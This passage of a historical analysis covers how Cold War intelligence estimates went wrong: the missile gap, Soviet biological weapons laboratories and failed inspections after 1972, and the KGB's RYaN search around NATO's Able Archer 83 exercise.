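Each service had a financial interest in its forecast. A high forecast of Soviet missile numbers strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, while a low one left more money for the Army and the Navy. Convair stood to sell more Atlas missiles if the threat was judged to be large. Senator Stuart Symington, who took Lanphier's claims to President Eisenhower, was a former secretary of the Air Force and was preparing to run for president.

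These interests predict the order of the forecasts well, but they do not explain most of the error. The Air Force's August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 196 launchers too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast was 146 too high, about three-quarters of the Air Force's error. The State Department, which also had no missiles to buy, forecast more launchers than the CIA. Even the Army and Navy, which had reason to favour a low number, were 46 too high.

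However, the forecasts were not fully independent. The Air Force had long supplied most of the analysis of Soviet bombers and missiles, so its interests may have influenced the other agencies' numbers. CIA analysts had an interest too, because they wanted a larger role in estimating strategic forces.

Suspicion about motives also helped discredit the Army and Navy forecasts, which were the closest to the truth. According to Kaplan, few people at the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because both services were competing with the Air Force for money. People there also distrusted the head of naval intelligence, who had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

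### Khrushchev's part in the alarm

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised "the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He was pressing the Western powers to accept his terms for Germany and Berlin, and he had good reason to seem stronger than he was. Two senior CIA missile analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June, according to Parkinson and Potter.

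Khrushchev therefore helped mislead American analysts into overestimating Soviet strength, as he intended. The bluff did him little harm while secrecy protected it, but it also helped the Americans who wanted a larger arsenal. Like Perle later, he seems not to have considered how his rival would react.

### The alarm in American politics

Eisenhower received his most alarming outside advice in November 1957, from a panel of scientists, business leaders and other experts. His administration had asked the panel, first led by Rowan Gaither, to study how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. Its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Security Resources Panel, 1957), became known as the Gaither report. The panel wrote that it had found no evidence since 1945 to refute the view that Soviet aims were expansionist. It started from that view and concentrated on capabilities, warning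 that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to catch SAC almost completely unprotected.

The panel proposed improving warning radars, dispersing bombers to more airfields, building fallout shelters and increasing the first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. If the alarm was false, some of these measures would do less harm than others. Warning radars would help bombers escape an attack but could not strike the Soviet Union, while 600 missiles could be used to attack first as well as to retaliate.

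Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force, took a similar argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959). He argued that what mattered was how much of the American force could survive a surprise attack, rather than which side had more missiles. The point was sound, but the danger still depended on the size of the Soviet force. According to Kaplan, RAND's strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles. They received the Air Force's estimates and did not know that other agencies were predicting as few as 50.

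In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress there was no missile gap. A year earlier, his predecessor had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Gates explained that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis of the estimates had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, replied that the new forecast also rested on better evidence, but the senators remained sceptical.

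Senator John F. Kennedy had been warning of a missile gap since 1958, and he made it part of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted the gap because he had asked his staff secretary what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and had learned that much of it came from assumptions about Soviet factories. He also had U-2 photographs, which he would not reveal to his critics. Kennedy's warning was therefore more reasonable given the public evidence than given what Eisenhower had, though even the secret estimates of Soviet missiles were far too high.

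### September 1961

The first successful American spy satellite returned usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. Early satellite pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel working secretly for the United States and Britain, said the missile gap was a hoax but warned that his country would eventually build many missiles.

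In June 1961 the agencies were still unsure whether they had found so few sites because the Soviets had built few or had hidden them well. Photographs taken in June and July resolved much of the doubt. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Only the Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50.

Although Americans had overestimated the danger to themselves, their allies already faced a large Soviet force. In the same estimate, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly within reach of NATO countries in Europe.

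### The American build-up and Cuba

Kennedy sped up the Polaris missile submarine program and expanded production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs soon after taking office in January 1961. He continued the buildup after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles.

In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, and that there was no evidence it planned to use that capacity fully. Because Washington could not be sure, it built more Minuteman and Polaris missiles. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans better. He still considered the decision justified, but acknowledged that it must have affected what the Soviets built next.

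This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In September 1961 the agencies still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs and could add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963. That estimate gave McNamara a reason to hedge, but it does not explain why he settled on 1,000 Minutemen. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the strategic analyst Desmond Ball attributes much of the build-up to domestic politics and bargaining with the armed services, which wanted even more missiles.

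Soviet leaders had reason to find American nuclear strength threatening. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. He meant to deter Khrushchev over Berlin. But forces that could do that much damage after being attacked could do even more if they struck first. McNamara told the journalist Robert Scheer in 1982 that, had he been the Soviet defence minister, he would have worried that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. His remark shows that the fear was reasonable, though it is not direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought.

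In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. In his memoirs he wrote that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but also that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. The plan called for 40 launchers. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the plan would have roughly doubled its land-based launchers within range of the United States. It could add them quickly because it already had plenty of shorter-range missiles.

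However, American-backed exiles had landed at the Bay of Pigs the year before, and the CIA was supporting sabotage in Cuba, so it was reasonable to fear an invasion. Khrushchev also sent tens of thousands of troops and short-range nuclear weapons, which were more useful for defending the island than for threatening American cities. Historians add other motives, including Berlin and the American missiles in Turkey. The missile balance probably mattered, but no one can say whether Khrushchev would have acted without the American build-up.

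### Wohlstetter, Team B and the opposite error

The missile gap became a favourite example of American exaggeration, but later forecasts underestimated Soviet deployments. In two 1974 *Foreign Policy* articles, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" and "Rivals, but No 'Race'", Wohlstetter compared the forecasts in the defence secretaries' annual reports during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Even the high ends of the forecast ranges were usually too low. McNamara had said in 1965 that Soviet leaders were not trying to match the American force, but the Soviet Union passed the American total of ICBMs around 1970 and kept building.

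Wohlstetter also found that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the early 1960s, which seriously undermines descriptions of the whole period as a spiral. But his figures do not rule out a Soviet reaction to the American build-up. Soviet leaders may have built so many missiles partly because they had been so far behind in 1961 and 1962. If so, American forecasters underestimated how the Soviet Union would react to a build-up that the United States had intended as a hedge.

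In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let three teams of outside experts challenge the intelligence agencies' work. The best-known "Team B" panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report. The panel accused analysts of mirror imaging. In its view, they assumed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, saw nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent, and they counted weapons without asking what Soviet strategists wanted them for.

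Team B was right that the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low, and right to warn against mirror imaging, since the Soviet armed forces did prepare to fight a nuclear war. But its charge of mirror imaging was too sweeping. The agencies had already written in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) that Soviet leaders wanted their long-range forces both to deter the West and to fight a war if one came.

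Team B's own forecasts were often too high. Its members expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it had by then. When they found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that one might already be in use, much as the Air Force had explained away the missing launch sites in 1960. The CIA later concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had almost stopped growing in the mid-1970s, and a 1989 review found that its estimates since 1974 had overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise. Team B had correctly identified past underestimates, but it pushed for higher estimates just as the agencies were beginning to overestimate again. Its organisers had chosen members for their more pessimistic view of Soviet aims, and they set up no team to look for overestimates.

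## Soviet biological laboratories after the 1972 ban

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons. Over the next two decades it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it in laboratories that claimed to do civilian work. Most of the Western officials who suspected the programme existed underestimated its size. The treaty gave them no right to inspect the laboratories, and when they eventually visited, they settled fewer questions than they had hoped.

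### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Britain had already proposed an international ban, and its draft prohibited research aimed at producing such weapons and provided for inspections. American and Soviet diplomats removed both provisions from the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

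The resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may therefore keep dangerous microbes to make vaccines or test protective equipment. However, the treaty has no system of *verification*, which means checking that members comply.

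Biological research, like AI, is *dual use*, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Even within military research, it is hard to separate defence from offence. Nixon's order allowed research into the offensive side of germ warfare where defence required it. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Leitenberg recalls looking in 1970 for features that would distinguish the two. He decided that an observer could perhaps tell them apart, but largely by relying on what they already knew or suspected about the country's aims. He recognised that this was circular. Inspectors cannot learn a country's aims from its laboratories if they must already know those aims to interpret what they see.

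### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian organisation. Together with institutes under the defence, agriculture and health ministries, it formed a network of 40 to 50 facilities. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the fullest history of the programme (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, 2012), gives the total workforce as 65,000.

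CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes two cover stories in its presentation of the book. The public heard that Biopreparat's institutes did civilian work, which was true of about 15% of it. People who knew there was more to it heard that the institutes were researching defences. Only staff with a special clearance officially learned about the weapons, and at one institute only 30 of 4,200 had that clearance. One senior scientist thought that only a child could have failed to guess. Even so, many employees could truthfully have told a visitor that nobody had ever mentioned weapons to them.

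Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet scientists had their own reasons to want the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the party leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering, where the Soviet Union was far behind the West. He may have said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs: "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the military programme, had to answer colleagues who thought a nuclear power did not need germ weapons. Zilinskas thinks both men argued that the Americans were likely to turn the new genetics into weapons. The American threat helped their case for funding, much as the Soviet threat had helped the US Air Force get funding.

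### Did Soviet officials believe the Americans were cheating?

Former scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, which claimed that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of them found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, and the KGB never offered any evidence, according to CISSM.

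American openness did little to counter the claim. Foreign journalists watched the United States destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that the United States was converting into cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so he saw the building much as the Army had left it.

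Mirror imaging may have added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal published a doctor's speculations about future biological weapons. Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers took the article as a statement of US policy, because a similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have had official approval.

American intelligence also encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States still had an offensive programme. From about 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to report that the programme was secretly continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever".

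Experts disagree about how much harm the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They suggested it may have led to a great expansion of Soviet anthrax work, as Bangor Daily News reported in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right if the deception influenced what the programme worked on but not whether it went ahead.

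Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception. But the papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision, and few of the scientists had access to top-level discussions, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that the Soviet programme went on for two decades even though Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could be operating. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the United States had disarmed, though they may not have told others. Belief in American cheating was probably common among the people who did the work, but less common among those best placed to check it.

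### Three readings of an outbreak

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents that followed. The CIA at first considered a weapons accident only one possible explanation. Analysts then went back to satellite pictures from the spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site, Compound 19.

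By March 1980, most US agencies saw a "high probability" that the site in Sverdlovsk still had an active weapons programme, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. They judged that the site had released more anthrax than peaceful work could require, and noted that Soviet officials, who usually announced natural epidemics, had said nothing. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but not that it proved the site was currently producing weapons.

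Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and anthrax did occur naturally in the region. The state news agency, Tass, called the American charge an excuse to speed up the arms race.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the agencies' explanation. Most of their reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Vets had also reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones, which fitted the Soviet account. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States, and called it "completely plausible". Other scientists pointed out that even a leak from Compound 19 might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

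Meselson could test the Soviet account properly only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. They studied autopsy slides, interviewed people and mapped where the victims had been.

Meselson and colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which was parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat could not easily explain this pattern, and autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

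The agencies had been right about the source, and Meselson now agreed with them. But the study corrected their assumption that contaminated meat had caused the later deaths, which analysts had made because deaths continued for nearly two months. The investigators rediscovered research from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to make people ill, so a single release was enough to explain all the deaths.

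The study established where the anthrax came from but not what it was for. Meselson's team estimated that a gram or less had escaped, an amount that defensive research might explain. American weapons experts thought the amount must have been far larger. Testimony from Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, revealed more about the purpose than the study's map did. He said that the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

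Some Russian officers never accepted either. In a 1998 interview, General Valentin Yevstigneyev said he had used a computer to compare three explanations, and that a plot to discredit the institute had scored higher than an accident there or a natural epidemic.

### Yellow rain

The United States made another accusation in the same years, on much weaker evidence. In February 1982, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had developed fungal toxins and given them to allied forces in Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia, where they believed thousands of people had died. The supposed weapon became known as "yellow rain". The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet for the public, presented the charge as fact.

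Meselson and other scientists disputed the accusation. They found that samples of the yellow spots were full of pollen, and argued that the spots were wild honeybee droppings. Later investigations did not substantiate the accusation, and CISSM lists no production of such toxins in the Soviet programme.

Wampler and Blanton suggest that the weakness of the yellow rain charge probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, because both charges came from the same agencies. It was reasonable to trust the agencies less after one bad accusation, but in this case it misled him. Officials who trusted the agencies because they were right about Sverdlovsk would have been misled about yellow rain.

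### What Soviet officials told one another

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Papers kept by a Central Committee official, which Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show how Moscow reacted.

In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet statement. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the proposal, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

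The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party leadership, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. According to CISSM, he added that the United States was doing the same. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, continued to deny the programme to Western leaders. When Alibek brought Karpov the official reply to the protest, Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

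Soviet diplomats had little chance of reassuring anyone. They did not control the programme, the military could veto what they disclosed, and the military also misled the president. Even a sincere assurance from the Foreign Ministry would therefore have been poor evidence about the laboratories.

### Inspectors on both sides

In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). Long negotiations beforehand had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of certain rooms. At another, technical staff said they were studying smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute, the hosts said the test chambers were for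 agricultural projects.

A Soviet team that included Alibek toured four American sites that December. The Los Angeles Times (2007) notes that the Soviets had assumed the United States kept its programme after the ban. The visitors saw decaying storage bunkers, derelict equipment for filling weapons, partly dismantled test chambers and an outdoor test range that still worked. The team officially claimed that the United States had a "mothballed capability", meaning one it could bring back into use. But Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the trip convinced him that the United States had no offensive programme.

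The official claim is weak evidence of what the Soviet visitors believed. Kelly saw it as an obvious attempt to match Western complaints, and Alibek later confirmed that the Soviet side had used deception before and during the visits. Alibek's own reaction shows that an inspector from a suspicious country can still conclude the other side is innocent. He may have found this easier because he knew what a working programme looked like.

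Kelly acknowledged that political interpretations based on other intelligence had influenced Western technical assessments of the Russian sites. He thought this was partly inevitable when the hosts would not give a full account. Experts ended up disagreeing about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

As with the imaginary computing centre, a visit may do little to narrow such disagreements. Suppose 90% of offensive programmes and 60% of defensive ones have a certain kind of test chamber. An inspector who was 90% sure of cheating should be 93% sure after seeing one, and a colleague who was 10% sure should be 14% sure.

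On later visits to three Russian sites, inspectors found large production areas built to withstand attack and space for weapons-filling lines. These features are hard to explain as vaccine research. But the United States also had old filling lines, so to interpret such lines, an inspector had to know when they were last used and whether anyone meant to use them again.

### Why the trilateral process failed

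In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on further visits, in what became known as the trilateral process. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia admitted it had violated the treaty until that March. The agreement opened non-military sites first and left the rules for military ones to later talks.

Russia and the Western governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories. Western teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including one they had already seen in 1991, but none was a military laboratory. Russian negotiators wanted to agree on definitions and procedures first, and they asked for access to American military medical laboratories abroad. They also counted neighbouring facilities as separate sites, so inspectors who wanted to see an adjacent facility would have had to give up a visit elsewhere.

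The agreement's promise of equal access created other problems. Gorbachev had first invited the inspectors without conditions, but Soviet officials soon asked for return visits. The visits kept the process going but shifted attention from the programme that had broken the treaty to Western sites. When the Russians asked to see two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene personally to get them in. Pfizer's anger later contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject a plan to add verification to the treaty.

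One visit, to Evans Medical in Liverpool, went much better. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, but the Russians suspected it of making anthrax. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors enough access to show that it was doing nothing illegal. An inspection could work when the host had an innocent explanation and was willing to let inspectors check it.

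Leitenberg blames the failure of the talks on Russian negotiators and on Yeltsin, who had lost interest. Kelly also describes a lack of collective resolve. Other disputes with Russia competed for attention, and the process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the US secretary of state that went unanswered. Both explanations are credible, but the closed military laboratories mattered most. Kelly considered Biopreparat peripheral to the programme, so even complete access to its institutes would have left the main question open.

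Kelly concluded that only a full Russian account of past and current work could remove the doubts, but none followed. By 2016, according to Zilinskas, the military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russia officially maintained that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme.

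## Operation RYaN and the Able Archer exercise, 1981 to 1983

The KGB, which told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was cheating on the ban on biological weapons, also warned of an American nuclear attack. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed conference of officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made it the KGB's "main objective" not to miss such preparations, according to the text of his speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington. The search for these preparations became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

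In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Some writers believe that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. The main American evidence is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the United States released in 2015 with many passages blacked out. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet files to argue that Soviet leaders did not fear such an attack.

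Soviet officials had grounds to worry about a surprise attack. According to the board, the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, but it kept no bombers ready for immediate take-off and only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines at sea. Its land-based missiles could launch within minutes, but its leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to decide. NATO also planned to station American Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, which by Soviet calculations would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. The Pershing II's range was about 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases, but sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, put it at 2,500 km. Reagan's missile defence plan, announced in March 1983, added to the worry because a shield might stop any Soviet missiles that survived a first strike.

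### What KGB officers looked for

In February 1983 Moscow sent a standing order to the KGB's stations in London and other NATO capitals. Moscow assumed that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never required before. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, notes that the KGB received money for 300 new posts to do this work.

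Some signs on the KGB's lists, such as alerts at military bases and NATO consultations about nuclear weapons, would obviously point to an approaching war. Others were part of ordinary life. KGB officers in the United States had to watch for movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. A catalogue from November 1984, which Miles summarises, also lists unusually full car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the closure of museums to evacuate their collections.

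A long list of indicators produces false alarms even if each indicator is fairly good. The final version, which the KGB and its allies completed only in 1986, had 292. If each indicator appeared by chance in 1% of peacetime weeks, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 95% of weeks, and an average week would have about three. An analyst who did not know how often each indicator appeared in peacetime could find evidence of war preparations almost all the time.

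### Reports without belief

None of the political officers in London who worked on RYaN thought an attack was near, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow asked for them. Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain and defected in 1985.

In March 1984 the head of the London station had an officer send Moscow a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The report drew on a British newspaper but went as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. Moscow also singled out a report on a local blood donor campaign for praise.

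KGB stations did not usually name their sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell when a cable repeated a newspaper story. They also could not see when its author doubted RYaN itself. The board describes a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. This is plausible, but the best examples date from several months after Able Archer, so they are not evidence that the cycle had frightened anyone by November 1983. The cycle also weakened fairly quickly. In January 1985 a senior official in Moscow responded with "a strong Russian expletive" when his friend, the acting head of the London station, tried to discuss RYaN.

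### The computer model

RYaN also had a computer program, which the KGB had begun developing in the mid-1970s to compare Soviet and American power. According to the board, the program combined tens of thousands of weighted items of military, economic and political data, chosen because Soviet specialists thought such factors had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, received monthly reports.

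The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, and that 70 would provide a comfortable margin. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board relays a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of its score dropping below 40. However, it found no sign that the program was connected to military plans, or that the Politburo had made its own plans based on the scores.

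The score measured capability, and KGB analysts inferred intention from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Ordinary economic growth could therefore look like the approach of an attack, even when nobody was preparing for war. If Soviet power stayed the same and American power grew by 12.5%, a score of 45 would fall to 40. The analysts' assumption may have been mirror imaging, since Soviet military writers held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would have an overwhelming advantage.

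The board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the program because most of them had trained as engineers. Miles disagrees, and describes RYaN in 1983 as a research project inside a KGB institute, still years from giving leaders usable warnings. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The board and Miles may partly be describing different things called RYaN, an older program that compared national power and a newer system meant to detect an attack. Miles makes a good case that the warning system was unfinished, but stations abroad already had orders to collect intelligence, and Soviet leaders could fear an attack without a working computer system.

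### Able Archer, day by day

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In late October the United States invaded Grenada. Able Archer followed in November as the last part of Autumn Forge, a yearly series of NATO exercises. It was a command-post exercise, in which staffs mainly exchanged messages instead of moving troops.

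The board identified several new features in the 1983 exercise. NATO tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In earlier years its forces had been at general alert throughout, but in 1983 NATO used messages to simulate their move from normal readiness through each stage of alert, as would happen before a real war. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

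| 1983 | NATO exercise | Soviet Union and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | | Unusual military preparations begin |
| 4 November | In the script, Soviet troops cross into West Germany | Air units stop flying, except for intelligence flights |
| 7 November | Exercise begins | Andropov, seriously ill, misses the celebrations of the 1917 revolution |
| 8 or 9 November | | Moscow asks KGB stations in Western Europe about an alert at US bases |
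| 9 November | Script moves to nuclear use, according to Miles | Armed fighters stand on alert in East Germany; alert ends, according to Miles |
| 10 November | | Halt in flying ends |
| 11 November | Exercise ends | Alert is over by now, according to the board |

One published history dated the start of the exercise to 2 November, which would make the halt in flying look like a response. A letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) corrects the dates using a US Air Force report. The halt began three days before the exercise, although Soviet intelligence knew that the exercise was coming.

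Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, though there was no general alert of Soviet forces. The board reports that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, and that crews stood ready around the clock with targets assigned. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Some missile units also raised their readiness, but Miles notes that their officers were told this was because of the holiday on 7 November.

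Few people in the West noticed the Soviet alert at the time. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their readiness and advised against raising American readiness in response. In a 1989 letter quoted in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, he recalled that "the absence of flying could always be explained". Photographs of armed MiG-23 fighters on 9 November were harder to explain, but by then the halt in flying had lasted most of a week. American intelligence pieced together the rest of the alert only after the exercise. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

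### How the Soviet side read it

Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, described American aims differently to different audiences. In July 1981, two months after his warning to the KGB, he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. In June 1983 he told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman that war could come through miscalculation. These conversations suggest that he worried more about growing Soviet weakness and accidental war than about a planned attack, even though he had ordered the KGB to look for signs of one.

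Kryuchkov pushed hardest for the search, although many of the KGB's specialists on the United States had reservations. The general staff, which commanded the armed forces, had better evidence. One of its officers, Geli Batenin, later said that the Soviet military listened to hourly test signals on NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognise a real order to fire. According to History News Network, another Soviet strategist thought the KGB exaggerated the threat because its officers were "generally incompetent in military affairs".

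The officials who knew most about the exercise seem to have been the calmest. East German intelligence had an agent at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who reported no preparations for war. Before the exercise began, the East German military had described the exercise script in detail, including the move to nuclear weapons, and had written that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered RYaN a "burdensome waste of time", and his minister, Mielke, complained that its list of indicators was too narrow.

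### How the Americans read it

According to the National Security Archive, a CIA analysis in December 1983 concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Britain, which had Gordievsky's information, took Soviet fears of war more seriously. In the spring of 1984 its ambassador raised the matter at the State Department, where an intelligence official had prepared a sceptical briefing meant to "discourage the British".

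In a joint assessment in May 1984, the American agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. They interpreted Soviet talk of war as propaganda against Reagan's policies and NATO's new missiles, and argued that a government expecting an attack would have alerted far more than selected air units.

That argument has some merit, but the analysts lacked information about many other Soviet units and may have assumed that these had stayed at normal readiness. A frightened government might also have kept its preparations small and secret to avoid provoking the attack it feared. The agencies admitted deep in the text that the worry could conceivably be genuine.

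A month later the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a more worried memorandum. It listed longer-term changes, such as converting tractor factories to make tanks and withdrawing military trucks from the harvest. Casey argued that these steps were too expensive to be bluster. This is the reasoning behind costly signals. The steps do suggest that Soviet leaders took the risk of war seriously, but they are weaker evidence that those leaders expected an attack in any particular week. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, struggled to believe that they could fear an American strike at all, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Acheson had made the same assumption about China in 1950.

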